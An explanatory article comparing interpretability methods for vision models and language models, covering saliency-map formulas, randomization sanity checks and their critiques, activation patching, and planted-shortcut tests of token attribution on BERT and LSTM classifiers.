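# How interpretability methods built for vision models have fared on language models

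## Image classifiers, language models, and what it means for a method to carry over

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. A neural network is a long calculation whose constants, called weights, come from training on examples, not from a programmer, so even the people who built a network usually cannot explain why it gave a particular answer. Researchers were building interpretability tools well before chatbots existed, and for much of that time they worked on image classifiers, programs that take a photograph and return a label such as "Siberian husky". Many of the tools that researchers now use on language models date from that period or closely resemble tools that do.

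*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the field's history into three threads: building models simple enough to read directly, such as decision trees; explaining why a large network made one particular decision; and explaining how it solves a whole class of problems. Much of the early work on the last two used image models. But probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's internal numbers, began in language research in 2015 and reached vision later.

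### From pixels to a label

InceptionV1 is the image model that comes up most often in this history. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes it under its competition name, GoogLeNet. The model sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, including separate ones for Siberian huskies and Eskimo dogs, which most people would struggle to tell apart.

InceptionV1 takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), about 150,000 numbers in all. It is a convolutional network, which means that its layers slide small grids of learned weights, called filters, over the picture. In the first layer, each filter covers 7 by 7 pixels and moves two pixels at a time. At each position, the network multiplies the pixel values under the filter by the filter's weights, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. The results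 form a 112 by 112 grid of numbers, which are high where the picture matches the filter. The first layer has 64 filters, so it produces 64 of these grids, called channels.

Later layers do the same to the channels of the previous layer. Pooling steps in between keep only the largest number in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the grid. The last convolutional stage outputs a 7 by 7 grid with 1,024 channels. The network averages each channel over the grid, computes a weighted sum of those averages for each of the 1,000 classes, and converts the sums into probabilities.

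Vision researchers often call a whole channel a "neuron", since a single filter produces every number in it. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons. It describes edge and curve detectors in the early layers and detectors for floppy ears and wheels in later ones.

### From tokens to the next token

A language model predicts the next token, which is a common word or a piece of a word. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) studied models with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A name like "Ralph" might be a single token when it has a space in front of it, but two tokens, "R" and "alph", when it doesn't.

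Current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "A report about the Impressionists", which should continue with "has" rather than "have". The model first looks up each token in a table, the embedding matrix, to get a vector (a list of numbers). The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every later layer reads from and adds to.

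Each transformer layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel to move information between positions. A head computes a "query" vector at the current position and a "key" vector at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets, and the weights sum to one. The head then transforms the vectors at those positions, takes their weighted average, and adds the result to the current residual stream. In the example, a head or chain of heads has to carry the information that "report" is singular past the plural "Impressionists".

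The feed-forward part works on each position separately. With x for the residual stream, it computes

x + g(x W_in) W_out

where W_in and W_out are weight matrices and g is a simple nonlinear function. Each column of W_in acts as a pattern detector. The numbers that come out of g are the transformer's neurons, and each one sets how much of a particular row of W_out the layer adds to the stream. A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries.

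GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 of these layers. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream at the last position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

### Some working terms

An activation is the number that a unit produces on a given input, where a unit is a neuron, a channel or any other internal quantity that a researcher chooses to study. The activations of a layer form a vector. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in that layer, such as 0.8 of neuron 3 minus 0.6 of neuron 7. A single neuron is a direction with all the weight on that neuron.

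Directions matter because a single neuron often doesn't correspond to a single concept. Unit 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues concluded that it wasn't detecting something cats and cars share, because images constructed to excite it contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. They call such a neuron polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons make a network's connections hard to interpret, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each amounts to 25 connections that nobody can examine separately. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Bereska and Gavves (2024) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that polysemantic neurons are especially common in transformers.

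A gradient gives, for each number in the input, the rate at which an output would change if that number rose slightly. If the gradient of the husky score with respect to one pixel value is 0.2, raising that value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.002. This holds only for small changes, so blacking out the pixel might change the score by a very different amount than the gradient predicts.

Activation patching replaces an internal activation with its value from another input and measures how the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such techniques for non-experts, explains it with three runs of a model:

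1. Run "The Eiffel Tower is in", which yields "Paris", and save the activations.
2. Run "The Colosseum is in", which yields "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one layer and position with the saved one from the Eiffel Tower run.

If the output then shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough, in this context, to carry the difference between the two prompts. Researchers repeat the swap across layers and positions to find which activations carry it.

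Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that a patch can only trace what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts here are English sentences about a landmark's location, so patching will not reveal the parts of the model that handle English or settle on a place name as the answer. A component can also matter even when patching it leaves the output unchanged, which *PatchLens* takes to mean that the relevant information lies elsewhere. If the model produces "Paris" only when components A and B both carry Eiffel Tower activations, patching A alone changes nothing, even though the model needs A to produce that answer. Patching either component in the opposite direction, from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run, would reveal its role because the model would no longer produce "Paris". If A or B alone were sufficient, the original direction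 would work better.

### What changes between the two

Pixel values are continuous, while tokens are discrete. A picture with one pixel made slightly brighter is still a picture, so a gradient points towards images that could exist. But a slight change to the embedding of "report" gives a vector that belongs to no word. Gradient methods still run on text, but they return a number for every entry of every embedding, and someone has to choose how to combine these into one score per token. Ferrando and colleagues give the length of the gradient vector as a common choice. Another is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, which measures something different.

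People can also judge images much faster than text. A researcher can glance at a page of photographs that excite a neuron and see curves in all of them, but would have to read twenty text passages, and what those have in common may be grammatical or a matter of tone. Researchers can also transform images in ways that have no obvious equivalent for text. For example, Olah and colleagues rotated pictures that excited one curve detector and found that it gradually stopped firing as the detector for the next orientation started.

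Vision and language models also differ in how their parts are connected. The weights linking an early curve detector in InceptionV1 to a later one form a 5 by 5 grid that is the same for every photograph, so a researcher can read it once. In a language model, the weights of an attention head fix only the rule for computing how much information flows from one position to another, and the amount depends on the text. Elhage and colleagues, who included *Zoom In*'s first author, Chris Olah, wrote that the approach used on InceptionV1 had to be "significantly rethought" for language models.

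They give the residual stream as another reason. Nothing in its design makes one entry of the vector more meaningful than any mixture of entries. One can rotate the whole space and adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it without changing the model's behavior. There is more reason to expect individual neurons to be meaningful, in both kinds of network, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. A tool that inspects units one at a time therefore has a natural target in InceptionV1 and in a transformer's feed-forward layers, but not in the residual stream.

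The outputs also differ. A classifier gives each picture one set of 1,000 scores, so "why did it answer 'husky'?" is a reasonably clear question. A language model's 300-token answer is 300 predictions, each of which depends on the ones before, and at every step tokens with nearly the same meaning split the probability. Researchers have to choose which of these probabilities to explain.

Moving from InceptionV1 to a language model changes both the data and the architecture, so a researcher cannot tell from a method's failure on text alone which change was responsible. Transformers can also classify images, which makes it possible to separate the two changes.

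### Four things that can carry over

The claim that a tool "works on language models too" can mean several things. The weakest is that the procedure carries over, so that someone can run the tool on a language model and get output of the expected form. Most tools that need only gradients or activations meet this standard, because image classifiers and language models both have them.

Validity, the degree to which a method's output correctly predicts or explains what the model does, is harder to establish. Sharkey and colleagues judge it by whether a hypothesis makes good predictions about the network's behavior, and they complain that researchers have too often treated hypotheses as conclusions. A tool can be valid on one network and misleading on another even when its output looks equally convincing on both.

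Findings can also carry over, meaning that the same structures appear in the new model. Olah and colleagues proposed a strong version of this, which they called universality. It holds that similar features and circuits form across models and tasks, where a circuit is a connected set of units and weights that carries out an identifiable computation. They labelled the claim speculative. If it were mostly false, they wrote, researchers would have to focus on a handful of important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

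Researchers check interpretability tools with tests such as the randomization test, which replaces a model's learned weights or training labels with random ones to see whether the tool's output changes. A test that was fair for images may be too easy to pass on text, or may measure something else there.

An invented example shows how one of these can hold without another. A delivery company has an image classifier that sorts photographs of parcels into "damaged" and "intact". An engineer writes a tool that covers one patch of a photograph at a time with grey and records how far the "damaged" score falls. The score usually falls furthest when the patch covers torn tape. To check this, she retouches 100 photographs of damaged parcels so that the tape looks whole, and the label changes to "intact" in 90 of them. She also finds a channel in the classifier that responds to ragged edges.

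The company then installs a language model that reads complaints and writes "refund" or "no refund". The engineer deletes one word at a time and records how far the probability of "refund" falls. The procedure has carried over almost unchanged, and deleting "torn" causes the biggest drops. But when she rewrites 100 of the refunded complaints so that nothing in them is torn, the output changes in only 30. Perhaps the model was reacting to the bad grammar that the deletions created, in which case validity has not carried over. Or her check may be flawed. Retouching the tape left the rest of the photograph alone, while rewriting a complaint also changed its length and tone, so the figure of 30 may be weak evidence for or against the tool. Whether the language model has a unit for torn packaging is a separate question, and she might find one by some other method even if her word scores turned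 out to be worthless.

### Timeline, 2013 to 2026

Most of these dates follow the bibliographies of Olah and colleagues and Sharkey and colleagues.

- **2013:** Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman publish saliency maps for image classifiers.
- **2014:** Szegedy and colleagues describe InceptionV1.
- **2015:** Köhn, and separately Gupta and colleagues, introduce probes in language research.
- **2017:** Vaswani and colleagues introduce the transformer. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert publish *Feature Visualization*.
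- **2018:** Adebayo and colleagues publish randomization tests for saliency maps.
- **2020:** *Zoom In* opens a series of articles on circuits in InceptionV1. Vig and colleagues apply causal mediation analysis, the family to which activation patching belongs, to language models.
- **2021:** Elhage and colleagues take the circuits approach to small transformers. Bolukbasi and colleagues examine strongest-example descriptions in the language model BERT.
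- **2022:** Elhage and colleagues study superposition in toy models.
- **2023:** Bricken and colleagues train sparse autoencoders, a kind of learned dictionary for activations, on a small language model.
- **2024:** Gao and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder with 16 million dictionary entries on GPT-4.
- **2025:** Sharkey and colleagues publish their review of the field's open problems.
- **2026:** *PatchLens* adapts activation patching for non-experts.

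## Saliency maps and the randomization tests

A saliency map scores each part of one input by how much it supposedly mattered to the model's output. For a photograph, researchers usually draw the scores as a heatmap, so a map for "Siberian husky" might be bright on the dog's face, or on the snow behind it. Researchers have many formulas for computing the scores, and these often give different results. Nobody knows the correct scores for a real classifier, so people tended to favour the maps that looked most sensible. In 2018, researchers at Google Brain computed maps for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and some of those maps looked just as sensible.

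### Five formulas

Below, S is the network's score for one class before the conversion to probabilities, and x_i is one of the numbers in the input. Simonyan and colleagues used the plain gradient in 2013:

∂S/∂x_i

Simonyan's group ignored the signs of the three colour gradients at each pixel and kept the largest, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

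Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the value it belongs to:

x_i × ∂S/∂x_i

Integrated gradients needs a baseline b, an input that stands for "nothing there", usually a black image:

(x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(b + α(x − b))/∂x_i dα

The integral is the average gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the picture. Averaging helps because a class score can level off. Once a picture is obviously a husky, making its fur slightly more husky-like may not raise the score, so the gradient at the picture itself can be close to zero even for fur that contributed to the score. The scores from integrated gradients add up to S(x) − S(b), a property called completeness.

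Guided backpropagation changes how the gradient is calculated. A program computes gradients backwards, from the output down to the pixels. On the way it meets ReLUs, the steps that replace negative numbers with zero. An ordinary gradient signal passes back through a ReLU only if the ReLU's output was positive. Guided backpropagation adds a second condition:

R_below = R_above if the ReLU's output and R_above are both positive, otherwise 0

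Here R is the signal travelling backwards. The resulting maps are cleaner, but they cannot show evidence against a class, as Wang and colleagues point out.

Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer. It averages the gradient of S over all positions of channel k to get a weight a_k, and then combines the channels' grids A_k:

ReLU(Σ_k a_k A_k)

In InceptionV1 this would give a coarse map of 7 by 7 cells. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to recover pixel-level detail. SmoothGrad, a common add-on, averages the maps a method produces for several copies of the picture, each with random noise added.

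A two-input model, S = −3x₁ + 2x₂, is enough to show how the first three methods differ. At the input (1, 4), S = 5 and the gradient is (−3, 2), so the first input has the larger score in absolute value. Gradient times input gives (−3, 8), so the second input has the larger score. Integrated gradients with baseline (0, 0) also gives (−3, 8), because the gradient is constant along the line from the baseline to the input. These scores add up to 5, which is S(1, 4) − S(0, 0). With baseline (1, 0), the scores are 0 and 8, which add up to S(1, 4) − S(1, 0) = 5 − (−3) = 8. The first input now scores 0 whatever its weight, because it has the same value in the input and the baseline. Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM do not apply here, since the model has no ReLUs and no convolutional layer.

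### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first compares a method's maps for a trained network with its maps for the same network after some or all of the learned weights are replaced with random numbers. The researchers randomized the weights in two ways. In cascading randomization, they started with the top layer, the one nearest the output, and worked down, layer by layer, until no learned weights remained. In independent randomization, they randomized one layer at a time and left the rest as trained, to find out which layers a method depends on.

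For the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training set, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled 7, and trained a new network on the shuffled labels. The network memorized them, getting more than 95% of the training pictures right, but did no better than chance on new ones. If a map explains how pictures relate to their labels, it should look different for this network than for one trained on the true labels.

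The largest experiment used Inception v3, a successor of InceptionV1, trained on ImageNet photographs. The researchers randomized this network in 17 stages. They also trained a small convolutional network and a network of fully connected layers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes). They ran the label test only on these small networks. Another model, Inception v4, estimated children's ages from X-rays.

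They compared maps using four measures. The first two are Spearman rank correlations, one computed with the signs of the scores and one without. Each ranks the pixels of both maps by score and compares the rankings, giving 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two pictures patch by patch, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges. As a calibration, they compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet pictures with random noise. All four measures stayed within 0.002 of zero, so a high value is not an accident. Noise is an easy comparison, though, since two maps may resemble each other simply because they come from the same photograph.

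Gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps showed no change under cascading randomization on any architecture or dataset. For the X-ray model, the guided backpropagation maps from the trained network and from a completely random one were virtually indistinguishable. Grad-CAM's pass depended on the similarity measure. Its maps on Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals, measured by SSIM, as those of the two methods that failed.

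For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on the metric. In a map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the unsigned rank correlation and SSIM still indicated similarity to the original map. But the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Roughly the same pixels had large scores as before, but whether each one counted for or against the class had become arbitrary.

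Shuffling the labels divided the methods in a similar way. The gradient maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Many integrated gradients scores changed sign, but the digit remained easy to see, and the researchers thought an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate one.

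### Why a random network can produce a convincing map

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. The two looked strikingly alike, especially for guided backpropagation and its variants. If an image shows a bird, people who expect the classifier to look at the bird will find a map that outlines it reassuring, even though an edge detector can produce a similar outline.

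They used a tiny network to show where the edges come from. It slides one 3 by 3 filter over a grey picture, applies a ReLU at every position and adds up the results. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is then

∂S/∂x_ij = Σ a_(i+k, j+l) w_kl, with k and l running from −1 to 1

where w_kl are the filter's nine weights and a is 1 where the ReLU is on and 0 where it is off. In an even patch of sky, the same ReLUs are on around every pixel, so the gradient is the same everywhere. At the edge of a wing the pattern of ReLUs changes, and the gradient changes with it. This happens whether or not anyone has trained the filter. The paper suggests, without proving it, that something similar happens when many such layers are stacked.

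Multiplying by the input adds a second kind of copying. Suppose random weights of 1 and −2 replace the −3 and 2 of the two-input model. The gradient goes from (−3, 2) to (1, −2), so the entry with the larger magnitude moves from the first input to the second. Gradient times input goes from (−3, 8) to (1, −8). The second input still dominates, partly because its value is 4 and the first input's is 1, and a heatmap without signs would look much as it did before. Adebayo and colleagues found the same effect when they multiplied real images by random vectors. It was strongest for mostly black images, such as MNIST digits.

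### Objections to the tests

The argument over integrated gradients had started a few months earlier, when a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), claimed that random and trained networks yield explanations that are similar both visually and numerically. *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), a reply from two of the inventors of integrated gradients, attributed this similarity to two choices in the analysis, dropping the signs of the attributions and including black pixels. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and with a black baseline every black pixel scores zero for any network, like the first input in the example with baseline (1, 0). These shared zeros inflate the rank correlation. Two random positive vectors have a rank correlation above 0.8 if half their entries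 are set to zero in the same places.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation between the trained and randomized networks' maps dropped to about 0.4, nearly the same as the 0.424 one gets by multiplying the same picture by two unrelated random vectors. When they restored the signs and included all pixels, it dropped to zero. They claimed only that the experiment had not shown integrated gradients to be untrustworthy. The later *Sanity Checks* paper reported signed and unsigned correlations side by side, which leaves little to dispute about the numbers, but a user who sees only an unsigned heatmap still cannot tell the trained network from the randomized one.

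Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of tasks. An MNIST picture contains only a digit. A correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a map for a random network may well highlight it too, so a close match between the two maps may reflect the pictures more than the method. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained model learns and which images the researchers test it on.

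They therefore built tasks in which a trained model and a random one should have different correct maps. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halves. In another, they placed two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from one group of classes. A network fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. Its guided backpropagation maps highlighted only the espresso, while those of a random network highlighted both photographs. Plain gradients behaved the same way, so both methods passed.

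These results, which Yona and Greenfeld present as example maps, count against the idea that guided backpropagation ignores the model entirely. On an ordinary ImageNet classifier, however, the method still produces almost the same map for a trained network as for a random one. If guided backpropagation and plain gradients both pass the test on suitable tasks, the test also gives no reason to prefer either, and Yona and Greenfeld concluded that it may be too weak a requirement to distinguish between the methods in use.

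Passing the randomization tests is still a reasonable minimum requirement. If a method gives the same map for a trained and an untrained network, the map can't show what training did. But a program that used the weights only to seed a random-number generator and then printed noise would pass both tests, even though its maps would be worthless. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, therefore calls the tests necessary but not sufficient.

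Noise is a practical problem as well. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that it gets nearly the best possible score when SSIM is the measure. One factor in SSIM is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Unrelated noise has a covariance of zero, which brings the factor close to zero, and the test reads low similarity as success. Gradients of ReLU networks are themselves rather noisy, so part of their good score may come from noise.

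Binder and colleagues also argued that a good method's map should not change completely under randomization. Cascading randomization leaves the lower layers as trained until late in the process. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the output depend on it, and an accurate map will leave the lake dark both before and after the upper layers are randomized. They also randomized single layers of ResNet-34, an image model with skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. The class scores before and after randomization remained clearly correlated, and if the output barely changes, the map should barely change too. A transformer's residual stream is also additive, so a map that changes little when one transformer layer is randomized may not mean that the method has failed.

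None of this explains why guided backpropagation's map of the X-ray persisted when every layer was random. But Binder and colleagues also covered parts of pictures with blurred patches and checked how well each map predicted the effect on the class score. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients, gradient times input or integrated gradients. Neither the randomization test nor the patch test is enough on its own to decide which map to trust.

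Results also vary with the model. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied the weight test to three networks that draw boxes around objects. They scored the changes by eye on 15 sampled detections, with higher scores for greater sensitivity to the weights. On EfficientDet-D0, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and the SmoothGrad versions of both all scored 7. On the older Faster R-CNN, the two forms of guided backpropagation scored 1 and the two forms of integrated gradients scored 5. The sample is small and the scoring subjective, but part of the gap arises because EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation has nothing to modify and reduces to the plain gradient. Many transformers also use smoother functions in place of ReLUs, so guided backpropagation's results on Inception v3 would be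 weak evidence about them.

Researchers still run the weight test in 2026, with more reservations, and have extended the idea to sparse autoencoders. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test only as a complementary diagnostic, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' findings. The choice of measure can reverse the result. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests a vision transformer that has a built-in explanation map. The maps before and after randomization had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which looks like a clear failure, but their highest-scoring tenths had an overlap of 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

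### Planted faults

Randomization tests show whether a saliency map changes when the model changes. To test whether the map is correct, researchers can train a model with a known fault and check whether the map shows it.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tried this with four faults and 15 methods of computing maps. For the first fault, they pasted every bird in a birds-and-dogs dataset onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network then classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the shortcut. They compared each method's maps with an ideal map that puts all the weight on the background. The SSIM was between 0.44 and 0.70 for 13 of the methods and below 0.08 for the other two.

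The researchers also used a second ideal map, which they built partly from each method's own map of the background without the animal. Every method scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on it, but the way the map was built makes these scores less impressive. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the picture, scored 0.075 on the first ideal and 0.98, the highest score, on the second. Still, most methods did put weight on the background.

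The other faults were harder to see in the maps:

- **Wrong labels.** The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels. For a mislabelled picture, the maps from this network and from one trained with the correct label had an SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99, so the maps gave little sign of the error.
- **Lost weights.** They re-initialized VGG-16, an older ImageNet classifier, from the top layer down. Guided backpropagation and several related methods again hardly changed. Sixt and colleagues had given a mathematical reason: methods of this kind converge on a pattern whose shape no longer depends on the upper layers.
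- **Wrong kind of input.** They gave pictures of clothes to a network trained on ImageNet. Its gradient maps had an SSIM of 0.57 with those of a network trained on clothes, but the rank correlation was about zero.

Then 54 people played the role of quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw pictures, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. With gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for the sound model, 2 for the one that relied on backgrounds and 1 for the one trained on wrong labels. The testers' reasons make this ordering weaker evidence for the maps, because they rejected the mislabelled model overwhelmingly for its wrong predictions. Most noticed that the maps for the background model highlighted unexpected places, but some recommended it anyway.

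All of these tests used faults the researchers knew about. In practice, an engineer often does not know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, and added one of three signals to the training pictures of a single class: a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. Bastings and colleagues had run a similar study on text in 2021.

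They checked that a model had learned the signal by adding it to pictures that the model had placed in other classes and counting how many moved to the target class. They called a model faulty if more than 85% moved, and sound if fewer than 10% did for every signal and class. The table gives the SSIM between each method's maps of tagged pictures and an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A useful method would score high for the faulty model and low for the sound one, which ignores the tag.

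| Method | Hand X-rays, faulty | Hand X-rays, sound | Dogs, faulty | Dogs, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Guided backpropagation, which failed the randomization tests, was the best method at highlighting a tag that the model used, but it was also the most likely to highlight one that the model ignored. For the dog photographs, the two columns are nearly the same for every method, and the plain gradient's map was closer to the "tag only" map for the sound model than for the faulty one. A bright tag in one of these maps is therefore poor evidence that the model relies on the tag.

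The researchers also compared the two models' maps of clean pictures, which are all an engineer would have if she had never noticed the tag. On the hand X-rays, the SSIM was 0.75 for guided backpropagation and between 0.35 and 0.39 for the other three methods. The researchers concluded that none of the methods would alert her. That is debatable for the three with lower scores, since their maps clearly differed, but two separately trained sound models might differ as much. None of the methods reliably exposed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and proposes another measure, which suggests that some methods may detect unknown signals.

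A second user study, with 200 people, compared SmoothGrad maps with two other kinds of explanation and with no explanation. Half the groups received a warning about possible spurious signals. People who saw only predictions gave the faulty models a median rating of 4 out of 5, and those with SmoothGrad maps gave them 3, with or without the warning. The only group that rejected a faulty model, with a median rating of 2, had received the warning and used TCAV, which tests a model for concepts the user names in advance.

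## Attributing a language model's output to words and internal parts

When researchers apply gradient methods to text, they get a number for every entry of every token's embedding and have to reduce these to one score per token. They can do this in several ways, which can rank the words of the same sentence differently.

### One score per token

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) lists three ways to turn a word's gradient vector into a single score: the vector's length, the mean of its entries, and its dot product with the embedding, which is gradient times input summed over the entries. Integrated gradients also needs a baseline. A vision model can use a black image, but the equivalent for a language model, a vector of zeros, is not the embedding of any word. Researchers have also used the average embedding and the embeddings of special tokens that stand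 for padding, an unknown word or a masked word.

Suppose a tiny classifier reads "film was dull" and computes a score S for "positive review". Each token's embedding has two entries, and S is a weighted sum of all six entries, minus 2, so the gradient for each token is its pair of weights. The last column uses (1, 1), the embedding of an imaginary mask token, as the baseline at every position.

| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Length | Mean | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients, mask baseline |
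|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1.00 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| was | (1, 0) | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| dull | (2, 1) | (−3, 4) | 5.00 | 0.50 | −2.0 | −3.0 |

"Dull" matters most when measured by gradient length. "Film" matters twice as much as "dull" when measured by the mean, because the −3 and the 4 for "dull" nearly cancel. Gradient times input also ranks "film" first, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros would give the same scores, since the weights are constant. The mask baseline ranks "dull" first again. S is −0.6 for the sentence, −2 for three zero vectors and 1.7 for three mask tokens, so the scores correctly add up to 1.4 with the zero baseline and −2.3 with the mask baseline. The two sets of scores measure the change in S from different starting points, and the sentence gives the user no basis for choosing between them.

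The methods also disagree on real models. Bastings and colleagues ran a film review that mentions Eastwood through BERT, a transformer that researchers often fine-tune to classify text. The token "eastwood" had the highest score in the sentence by gradient length, the lowest by gradient times input and a middling one by integrated gradients. A developer could not tell from these scores whether the classifier reacts to actors' names.

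### The randomization test on a sentence

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, ran the weight and label tests on images and text. For the weight test, they randomized the weights of an Inception image model and a BERT classifier fine-tuned on short film reviews, each from the top layer down. They compared integrated gradients with and without the usual multiplication by (input minus baseline).

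On images, maps made without the multiplier looked random from about the third randomized layer on, while those made with it still resembled the picture. On text, the scores changed immediately with or without the multiplier, and the median cosine similarity between the original scores and those from the randomized network was close to zero.

The researchers attribute this to the sum over embedding entries. Multiplying the gradient by the input copies a picture's bright areas into its map, but embedding entries have no such visible pattern, and their products with the gradient can cancel when summed. If random weights of (1, −2) replace the (−3, 4) for "dull" in the table, gradient times input gives 2 − 2 = 0, so the explanation gives the word no importance.

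The researchers conclude that results for images do not carry over directly to text. Their results support a narrower claim, because the main comparisons used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. When they compared the image maps by rank correlation instead, the correlation fell to about zero as soon as they had randomized the last layer, with or without the multiplier, and the median on text was also near zero. The difference is in what a person sees, since an image map from a randomized network can still show the outline of a bird, while a row of coloured words has no outline to recognize. The samples were also small, with ten randomizations per layer and at most ten examples.

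Integrated gradients therefore looks safer on text by this test. It did not turn out to be more accurate there.

### Planted shortcuts

Bastings and colleagues planted rules in text classifiers, much as Adebayo and colleagues had planted hospital tags in X-rays. They used film reviews of about 20 tokens (SST2), film reviews about ten times as long (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They enlarged each dataset by 20% with synthetic examples, which were ordinary texts with invented tokens inserted at random positions and a label that depended only on those tokens.

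The experiments used three rules that linked tokens to labels. In the simplest, a single token indicated the label. In the second, that token indicated the label only if another token appeared in the same text. In the third, two tokens appeared together and their order determined the label. Real classifiers learn similar rules. Earlier studies found that BERT largely ignores the rest of an IMDB review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10".

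To confirm that a model had learned its rule, the researchers tested it on texts that all contained the shortcut. Every model got at least 99.7% right, while models trained on the original data got 50%. The researchers then measured each method's precision, the share of its top-scoring tokens that belonged to the shortcut. They used the top token for the single-token rule and the top two for the others. The table shows precision for the short reviews. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text word by word and updates an internal state as it reads. LIME, the only method here that uses no gradients, masks random sets of tokens and fits a simple linear model to the outputs.

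| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, special-token baseline | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
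| LIME, 3,000 maskings | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

For the simplest rule, gradient times input found the right token every time in the LSTM but less than a third of the time in BERT. For the two-token rules, gradient length worked better in BERT than in the LSTM. Both models are text classifiers trained on the same data with the same planted fault, so a method can fail to transfer even from one text classifier to another. The researchers suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy, but they did not test this.

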